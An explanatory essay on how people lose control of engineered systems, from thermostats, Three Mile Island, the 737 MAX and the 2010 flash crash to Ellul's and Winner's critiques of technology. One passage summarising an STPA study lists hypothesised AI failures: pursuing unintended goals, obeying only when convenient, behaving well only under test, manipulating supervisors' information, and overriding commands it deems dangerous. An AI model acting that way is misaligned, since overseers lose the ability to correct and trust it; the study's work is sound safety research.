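# Loss of human control over engineered systems as a concern of AI safety researchers and technology critics

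## What does it mean to control something people have built?

Loss of human control over engineered systems means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop something they have made. The phrase can describe a car whose brakes have failed, but writers have also applied it to whole technologies, and in recent years above all to artificial intelligence (AI). The theme of technology out of control has persisted for at least several centuries, according to *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay comparing what different thinkers have meant by controlling a machine.

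AI safety researchers study how AI could cause severe harm and how developers and governments could prevent it. Many of them warn that advanced AI systems could act outside human direction, and that people could then be unable to correct them or switch them off. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised an early form of this worry in the mid-twentieth century.

Technology critics, from the French thinker Jacques Ellul and the American political theorist Langdon Winner to present-day writers, ask whether technology serves ends that people have chosen. The machines they discuss mostly work as their makers intended, but the critics complain that people end up arranging their lives and institutions around what the machines require.

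Control is the ability to set a goal for a system and reliably reach it, which includes correcting or stopping the system. This definition closely follows the one proposed in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). Choosing the goal matters as much as reaching it. If a heating dial jams at 20°C, the room may stay at exactly 20°C all winter, but a householder who wants 17°C has lost control of the heating. A claim about control is also incomplete unless it specifies who controls what.

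### The control loop

Engineers think of control as a loop. A controller senses what a system is doing, decides what to change, makes the change, and then senses again to see the effect. Caltech's summary of a textbook chapter on feedback lists the steps as sensing, computation and actuation, and treats this loop as the central concept of the field.

A thermostat is the usual example. Someone sets the dial to 20°C. The thermostat compares this with its sensor's reading of 18°C and switches the boiler on. The radiators warm the room, and at about 20°C the thermostat switches the boiler off. If a visitor then leaves the front door open, the room cools and the cycle starts again. *ECE 486 Control Systems*, a University of Illinois lecture course, lists doors, changes in the outside temperature and the number of people in the house among the disturbances that a thermostat has to counter.

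Any of the steps can fail while the others work. A sensor mounted above a radiator can read 20°C while the far side of the room is at 16°C, and the rest of the system then acts correctly on a false reading. Sensing can also be too infrequent, as in Chin and colleagues' imagined thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. The deciding step fails if the rule is wrong, as when crossed wires make cold air turn the boiler off, or if the rule is too rigid for new circumstances. A night programme that cools the house at eleven will do so even when someone inside is ill. The intervening step can fail because the boiler breaks down, or because a working boiler heats the wrong room or starts too late to help.

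A system can also fail when every part does its job. Radiators stay hot for a while after the boiler stops, so the room gets warmer than the thermostat setting. If the delay is long enough, the temperature keeps swinging above and below the setting instead of settling. Chin and colleagues give the example of a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, which picks up the amplified sound and sends it round again, louder each time, until a howl drowns out the voice of the person speaking. Testing the microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker separately would reveal no fault.

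### Enough responses for the disturbances

A sound loop can still be too weak for its surroundings. In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), gave this point an exact form, the law of requisite variety. "Variety" means the number of different states a thing can take. Suppose that, under any one response, different disturbances have different outcomes. Then

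number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

A controller with 4 responses to 12 kinds of disturbance cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below 3, assuming that different disturbances met with the same response end differently. At least one response must serve three or more disturbances, which then lead to at least three outcomes. With only one response, the controller faces all 12 outcomes. With two, it faces at least 6, and only with 12 could it hold the outcome constant.

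In a hypothetical room, twelve kinds of weather would leave the temperature 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 11 degrees below a target of 20°C, and the heater has four settings, which add 0, 3, 6 or 9 degrees. If the thermostat always picks the highest setting that does not overshoot, the room ends at 20, 19 or 18°C. No rule for choosing among the settings can produce fewer than three outcomes. This counts as control if the goal is to stay within two degrees of 20°C, but not if the room is a laboratory that needs exactly 20°C. If a blizzard would leave the room 15 degrees below the target, the strongest setting brings it only to 14°C, and the householder has lost control of the temperature even though nothing has broken.

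The result depends heavily on this assumption, which excludes the possibility that the surroundings absorb some disturbances without anyone's help. If thick walls make the twelve kinds of weather affect the room in only four ways, with three kinds sharing each effect, so that the room ends 0, 3, 6 or 9 degrees too cold, then the same four settings hold it at exactly 20°C. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this effect buffering and writes the law as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. Here V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of outcomes, disturbances and responses on a logarithmic scale, which turns the division into a subtraction, and K is the buffering. For the thick-walled room, the right-hand side is log 12 − log 4 − log 3 = 0, which corresponds to a single outcome. People can therefore improve their control over a system either by adding responses or by making its surroundings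 absorb more disturbances.

The law sets a minimum variety of responses that a controller needs, but meeting it doesn't guarantee control. A controller with plenty of responses may choose badly among them, or may be unable to tell which disturbance has arrived, which makes the extra responses useless. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in operation. For example, a heater powerful enough for a blizzard will still fail in one if its settings never let it run at full power. Calculating the minimum also requires a list of possible disturbances, which nobody has for a labour market or an election. Writers who apply the law to institutions therefore use only its general principle that more kinds of trouble call for more kinds of response.

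### Operator, developer and society

People who argue about whether a technology is under control often have different controllers in mind. The operator runs a system, the developer designs it, and society decides whether and how people may use it. Each has its own control loop, as the example of the car shows.

| Controller of the car | What they watch | How they intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: the driver | The road, the speedometer | Steering, braking, switching off the engine |
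| Developer: the manufacturer | Crash tests, faults that owners report | Redesign, recall |
| Society: voters, lawmakers, city councils | Accident figures, air quality, complaints | Licences, speed limits, taxes, closing streets |

Drivers can have full control of their cars while their society lacks control over traffic. Suppose a city's voters wanted short journeys and clean air, but have had traffic jams and smog for twenty years despite every measure their council tried. Each car still goes where its driver steers it and stops when she brakes, and the manufacturers have built exactly what they meant to build. Conversely, if a brake line bursts, one driver loses control of her car, but the city's control over its traffic is no weaker. The manufacturer decides what the brake pedal does but has little say, after the sale, in where anyone drives.

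An operator may have several levels. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company and its truck drivers. The company sets routes and offers bonuses, and it can achieve its goal of delivering parcels on time without driving the trucks itself. A driver can handle the truck very well and still make every delivery late because the company planned the route badly. Chin and colleagues therefore insist on asking who is in control and at what level. More control at one level can also mean less at another. For example, a law requiring manufacturers to fit speed limiters would give society more control over road speeds by taking some away from drivers.

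It is reasonable to doubt that "society" can control anything. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* quotes the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who argued in 1973 that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good, and hence no single goal to pursue. Watson and Brezovec, two social theorists whom Chin and colleagues discuss, go further and hold that outsiders can disturb a political system but cannot command it. Chin and colleagues reply that their dispute with Watson and Brezovec is largely one of framing. In their sense of the word, someone has control, though imperfect, if they watch how an institution behaves and shape its conditions so that the desired results reliably follow. That seems right, but it does not answer Rittel and Webber. A society that cannot agree on what it wants from cars fails the first half of the definition, setting a goal,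 and better ways of influencing the outcome will not help. Chin and colleagues do count this as a loss of control and compare it to a deadlocked parliament, which implies that society can lack control over a technology for reasons unrelated to the technology.

### What control is not

Prediction and control are different, though easily confused. People can predict tomorrow's sunrise without controlling it, and Chin and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of control by requiring that the goal not be a foregone conclusion. Control without much prediction is also common. A thermostat holds a room at 20°C without forecasting the weather or who will open the door, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. A control textbook from Pearson calls this closed-loop control and contrasts it with open-loop control, which doesn't use such a measurement. A timer that runs the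 boiler from six to eight every morning is open-loop, so how well it works depends on somebody's guess about how cold the mornings will be. Closed-loop control still needs one kind of prediction, because the thermostat's designer must know that running the boiler will warm the room.

People can control a device without understanding how it works. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people about how they set their thermostats and estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held a "valve theory", in which the dial works like a gas tap and turning it further makes the heat come faster. The theory is wrong because a thermostat is only a switch that responds to temperature, as Chemistry World's *Making thermostats possible* explains, and how much heat the radiators give off depends on other things. Kempton nevertheless argued that such homemade theories can be useful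 to the people who hold them. Someone who comes home to a cold house and turns the dial to 30°C doesn't heat it any faster, but the house does get warm, and she turns the dial down when she is warm enough. The percentages are an old estimate based on interviews, so they deserve some caution, but *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, a later British investigation, also found householders with distinct and inaccurate ideas of how their heating worked.

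An operator can control a machine she misunderstands, at least under ordinary conditions. Her misunderstanding becomes a problem in unusual conditions, when she has to work out which part has failed. A person can also understand a machine without controlling it. For example, an engineer on the pavement may know exactly why a runaway truck will not stop.

Owning something is also different from controlling it. Someone who rents a car controls it for the weekend without owning it. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* retells a story by the security writer SwiftOnSecurity about Jessica, a teenager with a hand-me-down laptop. She cannot afford security software and has more pressing worries than learning to find and run the free kind. Intruders end up recording her through the laptop's camera, microphone and keyboard without her knowledge. Jessica is a composite character, so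 her story illustrates a possibility but does not show how common it is. She owns the laptop and it still responds to her typing, but she cannot keep what she does on it private or stop the recording. The essay uses her to make a point about whose story people tell. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, the apprentice gets into trouble by enchanting a broom to do his work and being unable to stop it, whereas Jessica designed nothing and gave no careless order.

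### Why it matters whether the two groups mean the same thing

If AI safety researchers and technology critics are warning about one danger, then the long record of cars, power stations and factories is evidence about AI, and a remedy that satisfies one group should go a good way towards satisfying the other. The remedies they usually propose give some reason for doubt. By the account in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, engineers who follow Wiener want better ways to specify what a machine should do, to foresee what could go wrong and to limit the damage. Critics who ask who designs a technology and who is left out want the affected communities to have a voice in its design and use. (The essay's author admits to having favourites among these views and is scornful about some fears of hostile AI, so the piece is more useful as a map of positions than as a judge between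 them.)

A dependable off switch for an AI system would give engineers much of the control they want, because an operator could stop the system if it began to do harm. It would settle much less for a technology critic, who would want to know who may press the switch and whether a society that had come to rely on the system could still do without it.

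## How has control been lost over earlier machines?

Shutting down a machine does not always restore human control over it. On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed. Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction ends, so cooling water still had to cover it. But a relief valve that had opened to let off pressure stuck open, and water drained out through it. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Another instrument made the cooling system appear too full, so they cut back the emergency pumps refilling it. More than two hours passed before anyone shut a second valve behind the stuck one, and about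 half of the core melted.

No part of the plant had aims of its own. The operators had pumps and valves that could have saved the core, but they lost control because they were wrong about where the water was.

### Normal accidents, and organisations that avoid them

The American sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory on this accident in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classed systems by their interactions and their coupling. Interactions are complex when parts of a system affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. They are linear when trouble spreads in an expected sequence, as on an assembly line where one stopped machine visibly leaves the next without parts. Coupling is tight when one event leads quickly to another, with no spare time, stock or alternative route. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling,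 since a department can lose a lecturer in mid-term and go on teaching. A dam has tight coupling but fairly linear interactions. Perrow classed nuclear plants as having both complex interactions and tight coupling.

In such a plant small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and the damage spreads before anybody has worked out the cause. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because he thought the structure of the system makes them unavoidable in the long run, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. The valve that stuck at Three Mile Island was a safety device. Managers also need people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, because the interactions are complex, and drilled responses planned from the centre, because the coupling is tight. Perrow doubted that one organisation could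 provide both. He concluded that people should give up some technologies, including nuclear power, instead of trying to make them safer.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, answered this pessimism in the 1980s by studying "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous technology with very few accidents. They found that US Navy aircraft carriers combined a strict chain of command with local decision-making, as Perrow had doubted an organisation could. While aircraft are landing, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop a landing. The crews trained constantly, had several people watch the same operation, and expected sailors to report their own mistakes.

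The dispute remains open. The Berkeley group chose its organisations for their good records, which can be partly due to luck. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, describes a string of near-accidents behind the apparently excellent record of American nuclear weapons handling, some of which began with the safeguards themselves. But Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, so forty years without an accident at a plant neither support nor refute it. His main example, Three Mile Island, is also hard to reconcile with the claim that such accidents are unavoidable. In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced the same kind of stuck valve and had also cut back the emergency water, but they found the valve in about twenty minutes. The industry had the information it needed, but its own control loop, which should have carried lessons from one plant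 to the next, failed to get a clear warning to the control room at Three Mile Island.

### What automation leaves to people

Designers who see operators make mistakes often respond by giving more of the work to computers. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), explained why this can make matters worse. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators, including emergencies that nobody could specify in advance. Handling those emergencies takes more than average skill, but the operators now get hardly any practice.

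Bainbridge described what operators lose when they only monitor a process. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions. After months of watching a screen, the same operator may overshoot, set the process swinging around its target, and be unable to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own clumsiness. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use. An up-to-date picture of the plant's condition takes time to build, so operators of manually run plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, but someone who must take over from a computer in an emergency does not have that time.

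Watching the computer is hardly easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If the plant uses a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, then no person can check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She added that the supervisors of her day were living off skills they had gained by running plants by hand, which later generations would not have. (At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.)

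Her paper's argument rests on other people's studies and on experience in industry, not on an experiment of her own. Later research on driving supports much of it but also shows something she did not predict.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reported three test-track experiments by the carmaker Volvo with 106 drivers. The crash figures come from 76 of them, and *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) described their test. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, while a safety driver controlled it from the back seat. The Volvo followed another car at up to 70 km/h for half an hour. Then the car in front suddenly changed lane, revealing either a garbage bag or a stationary balloon made to look like a car, about three seconds ahead. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

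Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had told the drivers beforehand that the system had limits and that they must supervise it, and had given examples such as objects in the lane. Reminders appeared when drivers looked away too long or too often. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, which made no difference to how they responded. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

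All 76 drivers used automation, so the figure does not show how many would have hit the object while driving themselves. The drivers also described their trust and expectations after the event, when hindsight could have affected their answers. Even so, 21 collisions among people who had instructions, reminders and a clear view are hard to explain by carelessness alone.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for people's wider tendency to accept an automatic system's output, or to assume that all is well when it gives no warning, despite evidence to the contrary. Examples in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* include drivers who followed satellite navigation into rivers, and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency.

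On a public road, a driver who hit an object in this way would probably take the blame, since she had instructions in the car's manual to supervise it. Madeleine Clare Elish, who researches how people work with automated systems, calls the driver's position the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and Elish wrote in a 2019 paper, quoted by The Straits Times, that the human in an automated system may likewise become a part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. Her idea concerns blame more than control, but it helps explain why the same failure can happen twice, since nobody has a reason to redesign the machine if an inquiry stops at the operator's mistake.

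### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people within five months, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020). Both involved the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle.

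Every 737 MAX has two sensors for this angle, but Boeing designed MCAS to rely on only one, contrary to a requirement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, according to a fact sheet from the House Transportation Committee (2020). On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard, that sensor was misaligned, as Bellamy (2019) reported from the Indonesian investigators' findings. The software pushed the nose down, as it was designed to do when the nose was too high, although the nose was not too high. Each time the pilots moved the tail to bring the nose back up, the software could move it the other way and push the nose down again.

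Boeing relied on the pilots as the backup. It had followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, and it had not examined repeated false activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The Lion Air crew took longer than three seconds and did not understand what the aircraft was doing. They could have stopped it from the cockpit by cutting the power to the motor that moves the tail. Another crew had done this the previous evening, when the same aircraft had the same fault, and landed safely, but nobody gave the next crew a full account of that flight.

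Cutting the power to the motor stopped MCAS but did not always give the pilots back control. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also cut the power, according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary account, but then could not move the tail by hand, probably because of the force of the air at high speed. They turned the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

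Control also failed at the manufacturer and the regulator. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) summarises the causes that House investigators listed, including pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, a culture of concealment at Boeing, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight. If a regulator depends on a company for its knowledge of an aircraft and the company conceals faults, the regulator acts on false information, much as MCAS did. Democratic majority staff on the House Transportation Committee wrote its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), so some readers may suspect political bias. But Indonesian investigators had already reported a breakdown in the oversight of certification, as Bellamy noted, along with failings in pilot training and reporting. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX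 only in March 2019, after its second crash.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American stock prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The trouble came from the interaction of many programs, most of which did what their owners had written them to do. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulate American markets. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues reproduced the official timeline in *The Flash Crash* (2010).

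At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

This rule works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they were passing the same contracts to one another. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to figures from the official report cited in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The program could not distinguish this volume from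 real demand. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes the resulting loop, in which selling raised the volume and the higher volume sped up the selling.

A simplified calculation gives the point at which such a loop runs away. Suppose that other business accounts for B contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells produces m contracts of trading within the minute, counting the sale itself and every later resale. If the program sells x contracts in one minute, then

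sales in the next minute = 0.09 × (B + m × x).

With B = 10,000, sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute when m = 1 and about 1,640 when m = 5. Once m reaches 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11, sales grow every minute and never settle. The numbers are hypothetical, and the formula leaves out how other traders react to falling prices. But it shows that the rule could be harmless on an ordinary day and dangerous on a day when each contract changed hands a dozen times.

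By 2:45:28 the E-Mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and orders to buy had dropped below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and soon began to recover. But the pause did not cover individual shares, and many kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades filled orders from ordinary investors.

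CME objected to the emphasis on a single seller. In a response reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. This defence is weak because fast traders reselling contracts to one another had inflated the volume, and the sale was still the largest daily change in any trader's E-Mini position that year. CME had a stronger argument that the market was already in trouble before the sale began, and the official report accepts this. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders worsened the crash but did not cause it. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, also blamed no single culprit in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010).

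### Accidents as failures of control

Broken parts explain little about the crash of 2010. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to cover accidents of this kind as well as ordinary breakdowns. It treats safety as a matter of control. Every system has limits within which it is safe, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. Controllers at several levels, from software to regulators, have to keep the system within those limits, and accidents happen when they fail to. Each controller relies on a "process model", its representation of the system's state and how the system will respond. At Three Mile Island, the operators' process model was wrong because they thought an open valve was closed.

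Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), applies this thinking before anything goes wrong. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and work out how each control action could become unsafe and what could cause this. STPA recognises four kinds of unsafe control action, and the accidents above include an example of each.

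| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act when it needs to | No market-wide pause stopped trading in individual shares as they collapsed in 2010 |
| The controller acts when it should not | MCAS pushed the nose down although the angle was safe |
| The controller acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The Lion Air pilots responded later than Boeing's safety analysis assumed |
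| The controller keeps an action up for too long or stops it too soon | Operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency water while the core still needed it |

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to look for ways people could lose control of AI. It examines each part of a simple control loop in which people supervise a system containing an AI while it is in use. Many of the failures it identifies have close parallels in older machines. Supervisors may react too slowly, or rely on the AI for something it cannot do, as some Volvo drivers did with their cars. They may drop safeguards after a period without incident that was due to luck. They may also recognize that they should switch the system off but refuse because their revenue or an essential service depends on it.

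Barrett and colleagues also list failures that have no parallel in a relief valve or a tail motor. An AI system might pursue a goal its designers did not intend, and obey commands only when they did not interfere with that goal. It might behave well during tests because it could tell they were tests, or manipulate the information its supervisors receive. In another case, the AI understands the intended goal better than its supervisor does, and ignores a command because obeying would be dangerous. The outcome might be good, but the supervisor would still have lost the ability to direct the system.

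The researchers arrived at these possibilities by reasoning and did not estimate how likely any of them is. They tried their list on an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools) to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found the list easy to use and many of its entries relevant, but this is modest evidence because they wrote both the list and the case. They did not compare STPA with other methods, and they left out groups of interacting AI agents and systems that improve themselves. They consider it an open question whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people.

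### What the accidents share, and which remedies worked

In each of these accidents, a controller acted on an inaccurate model of the system, and the situation then worsened faster than anyone could correct it. Telling people to pay more attention did little about either problem. Volvo's reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. In a related experiment, however, the car asked drivers to take over shortly before the hazard came into view, and all of them did so without a collision.

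Better information and better design have a stronger record. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear regulator required plants to show the actual position of their relief valves, and the industry made more use of simulators to train operators for emergencies. No American power reactor has had a meltdown since, though so many reforms were introduced together that nobody can credit any one of them. Boeing rewrote MCAS, and the FAA approved the new version in November 2020. It compares the readings of both sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. These changes fixed sensing, deciding and intervening separately, rather than relying entirely on pilots to react faster.

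The useful remedy in the stock market was to pause trading. The events of one afternoon don't prove that the five-second pause caused the recovery, but Kirilenko and colleagues thought it promising enough to recommend wider use of short pauses. Regulators had already begun a trial of circuit breakers in June 2010, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

A market can stop for a few seconds with little harm, but an aircraft in flight has to keep going. Bainbridge drew this distinction in 1983. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she wrote, the machine should do it automatically. Where people must keep the process going, they need regular practice. The Straits Times has reported that airlines now encourage pilots to fly by hand from time to time. Bainbridge thought an operator could not usefully respond to failures that unfold within seconds, so these needed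 a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the process. Perrow came to much the same view of nuclear power a year later, starting from the way organisations work.

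## What do critics of technology mean when they call it out of control?

Perrow's advice to give up nuclear power assumes that a society can decide against a technology and then do without it, which many technology critics doubt. They worry less about a meltdown than about a plant that runs well for forty years, while the towns around it come to depend on its electricity for their homes and factories and nobody can say who decided that they should.

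In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) used the title phrase as a label for any view that technology has escaped human control. He found such views among novelists, scientists and philosophers from the early nineteenth century onwards. The physicist Werner Heisenberg thought that technical civilisation had spread far beyond human control, and compared it to a biological process. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith warned Americans that they were becoming servants of the machine they had built to serve them. Winner himself called the idea "patently bizarre", at least on the surface.

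Winner also reported some good objections. The political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the idea that machines could develop wills of their own. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men", and thought that talk of captivity to weapons drew attention away from the officials who order them. Belief in runaway technology can serve as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, partly blamed unleashed technology for the crimes of the regime he had served. Winner rejected Speer's defence and granted that the objections made sense, but he still wanted to know why so many intelligent people believed something so unlikely.

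### Ellul's account of technique

Winner took the idea most directly from *The Technological Society* (1964; French original 1954) by Jacques Ellul, a professor at Bordeaux. Ellul used "technique" to mean all the methods, in every field of life, that people have arrived at by reasoning and that are the most efficient of their time. Machines are only one part of technique, and his examples range from shaving to organising the Normandy landings.

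People have always had techniques, but Ellul thought that something changed when they began to compare methods deliberately to find the best one. A traditional swordsmith shaped a blade without calculation, whereas a scholar who tabulates the efficiency of such blades can rank every sword and discard all but one. In *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, Heystee (2023) explains that Ellul saw older techniques as few, local and bound up with custom, so people could fit them to the life they wanted.

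Ellul often writes as if technique were alive and had plans. Heystee points out that Ellul does not mean this literally, since technique exists only in what people and machines do. Ellul's six characteristics of modern technique are therefore best read as claims about how people behave once they look for the most efficient method in everything they do.

Automatism means that calculation determines which method is chosen. A delivery firm compares two routes, finds that one is twelve minutes shorter and sends the van that way. Nobody makes a personal decision, just as nobody decides that 4 is greater than 3. Ellul added that efficient methods replace less efficient ones, as when a firm that keeps using the slower route loses customers to its rivals.

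Ellul used "self-augmentation" to mean that technique grows through small improvements by thousands of people, none of whom needs to intend the overall result. For example, the internal-combustion engine made new vehicles possible, and each of these gave other engineers new problems to solve. He concluded that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible and keeps multiplying.

Monism, or oneness, means that people cannot keep the good techniques and discard the bad. One of Ellul's examples is the police, who need information about everybody to be certain of catching criminals. The files that help them find a murderer therefore also cover people who have done nothing wrong.

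He used the textile industry to illustrate the linking of techniques. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. Inventors then built spinning machines, which produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and the power loom followed. Factories full of looms then needed new methods of transport, finance and management.

Universalism means that the same techniques spread to every country and every activity. A container port, for example, works in much the same way in Rotterdam and Shanghai. Ellul wrote that there was even a technique of friendship and a technique of swimming.

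The last characteristic, autonomy, means that people judge techniques by technical standards alone, and that no moral, political or economic objection stops an efficient technique for long. Ellul cited the French politician Jacques Soustelle, who said in 1960 that the atomic bomb was necessary because it was possible.

The first five characteristics support the sixth by elimination, although Ellul did not set this out as a formal proof. Each rules out one way people might direct technique from outside.

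| What people might try | Why Ellul thought it would fail |
|---|---|
| Choosing a less efficient method | Automatism: calculation settles the choice, and competitors punish anyone who ignores it |
| Calling a halt to development | Self-augmentation: growth comes from countless small steps that nobody directs |
| Keeping the good uses and dropping the harmful ones | Monism: the same methods serve both |
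| Reforming one technique at a time | Linking: the others depend on it and push it back into line |
| Moving to a place or an activity without it | Universalism: hardly any are left |

Ellul's later work explicitly treats technique as a system in which a change to any part affects the whole. *Ellul and Technique* gives his later list of technique's characteristics, which separates what it is like, including its autonomy and unity, from how it progresses, including self-augmentation and a tendency to accelerate.

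An argument by elimination fails if any of the possibilities it rules out remains open, and automatism is probably the easiest step to challenge. Four is greater than three, but someone has to decide what to count before arithmetic can settle a choice. The shortest route for the van, for example, may burn more fuel than another or take it past a school. Ellul's answer was that people count whatever is easy to count and leave out the rest. That is often true, but it makes automatism depend on people's habits, which can change.

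Ellul was equally doubtful about remedies. He called self-correcting machines, such as automatic pilots, techniques of the second degree, which people build to master the first machines and then depend on as well. He also dismissed the hope of giving technology a new humanist purpose, whether communist or not, and thought that experts who set out to measure human needs would keep only the measurable ones. His complaint is mainly about the choice of goals, since better controls do not help people who no longer know what they want to achieve, or why.

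### Could evidence show that Ellul was wrong?

At the end of his book Ellul wrote of the technical world, "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided," but in his foreword to the American edition he denied being a fatalist. He described how society as a whole behaves and left individuals free to act differently. He also named three things that would prove his forecast wrong: a war destructive enough to end technological society, an intervention by God, or a growing number of people who saw the threat and set out to change course. He did not say how many people would have to do this, or how far they would have to change the course, so no election or protest movement could clearly meet the last condition.

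Some of Ellul's narrower claims are easier to check. According to the sociologist Robert Merton's foreword to *The Technological Society*, Ellul held that beyond a certain level of technique an economy has no effective alternative to planning, and that dictatorship gains power as the form of government best suited to technique. Those predictions have fared poorly since 1964. China turned towards markets from 1978, and the Soviet Union was abandoning central planning by the time it broke up in 1991. A follower of Ellul might reply that markets turned out to be the more efficient technique, but if both planning and its end would confirm the theory, neither is evidence for it.

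Refusals are also a test of Ellul's claim that technical progress is irreversible. Austria finished building a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, but in November 1978 its voters decided, by a margin of about one percentage point, not to start it, and it has never run. If Ellul meant that no society can turn down an efficient technique it already has, Zwentendorf is a counterexample. If he meant only that technique as a whole keeps advancing, the case doesn't refute him, because Austrians went on using electricity from other sources, but then no single refusal could refute him.

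A much weaker claim than Ellul's is that refusals of a technique are rarer, more expensive and shorter-lived when many other techniques already depend on it. Historians could test this by looking for cases that contradict it. Austria's refusal of its reactor fits the claim, because nobody relied on the reactor yet.

### Winner's three failed beliefs, and the car

Winner looked for what was true in the complaints without assuming that technique is a force. He started from three beliefs that most people hold about human inventions: that their makers understand them best, that people firmly control them, and that they are neutral tools that do good or harm depending on the user. Winner argued that advanced technology has made all three beliefs unreliable, even though they seem obvious.

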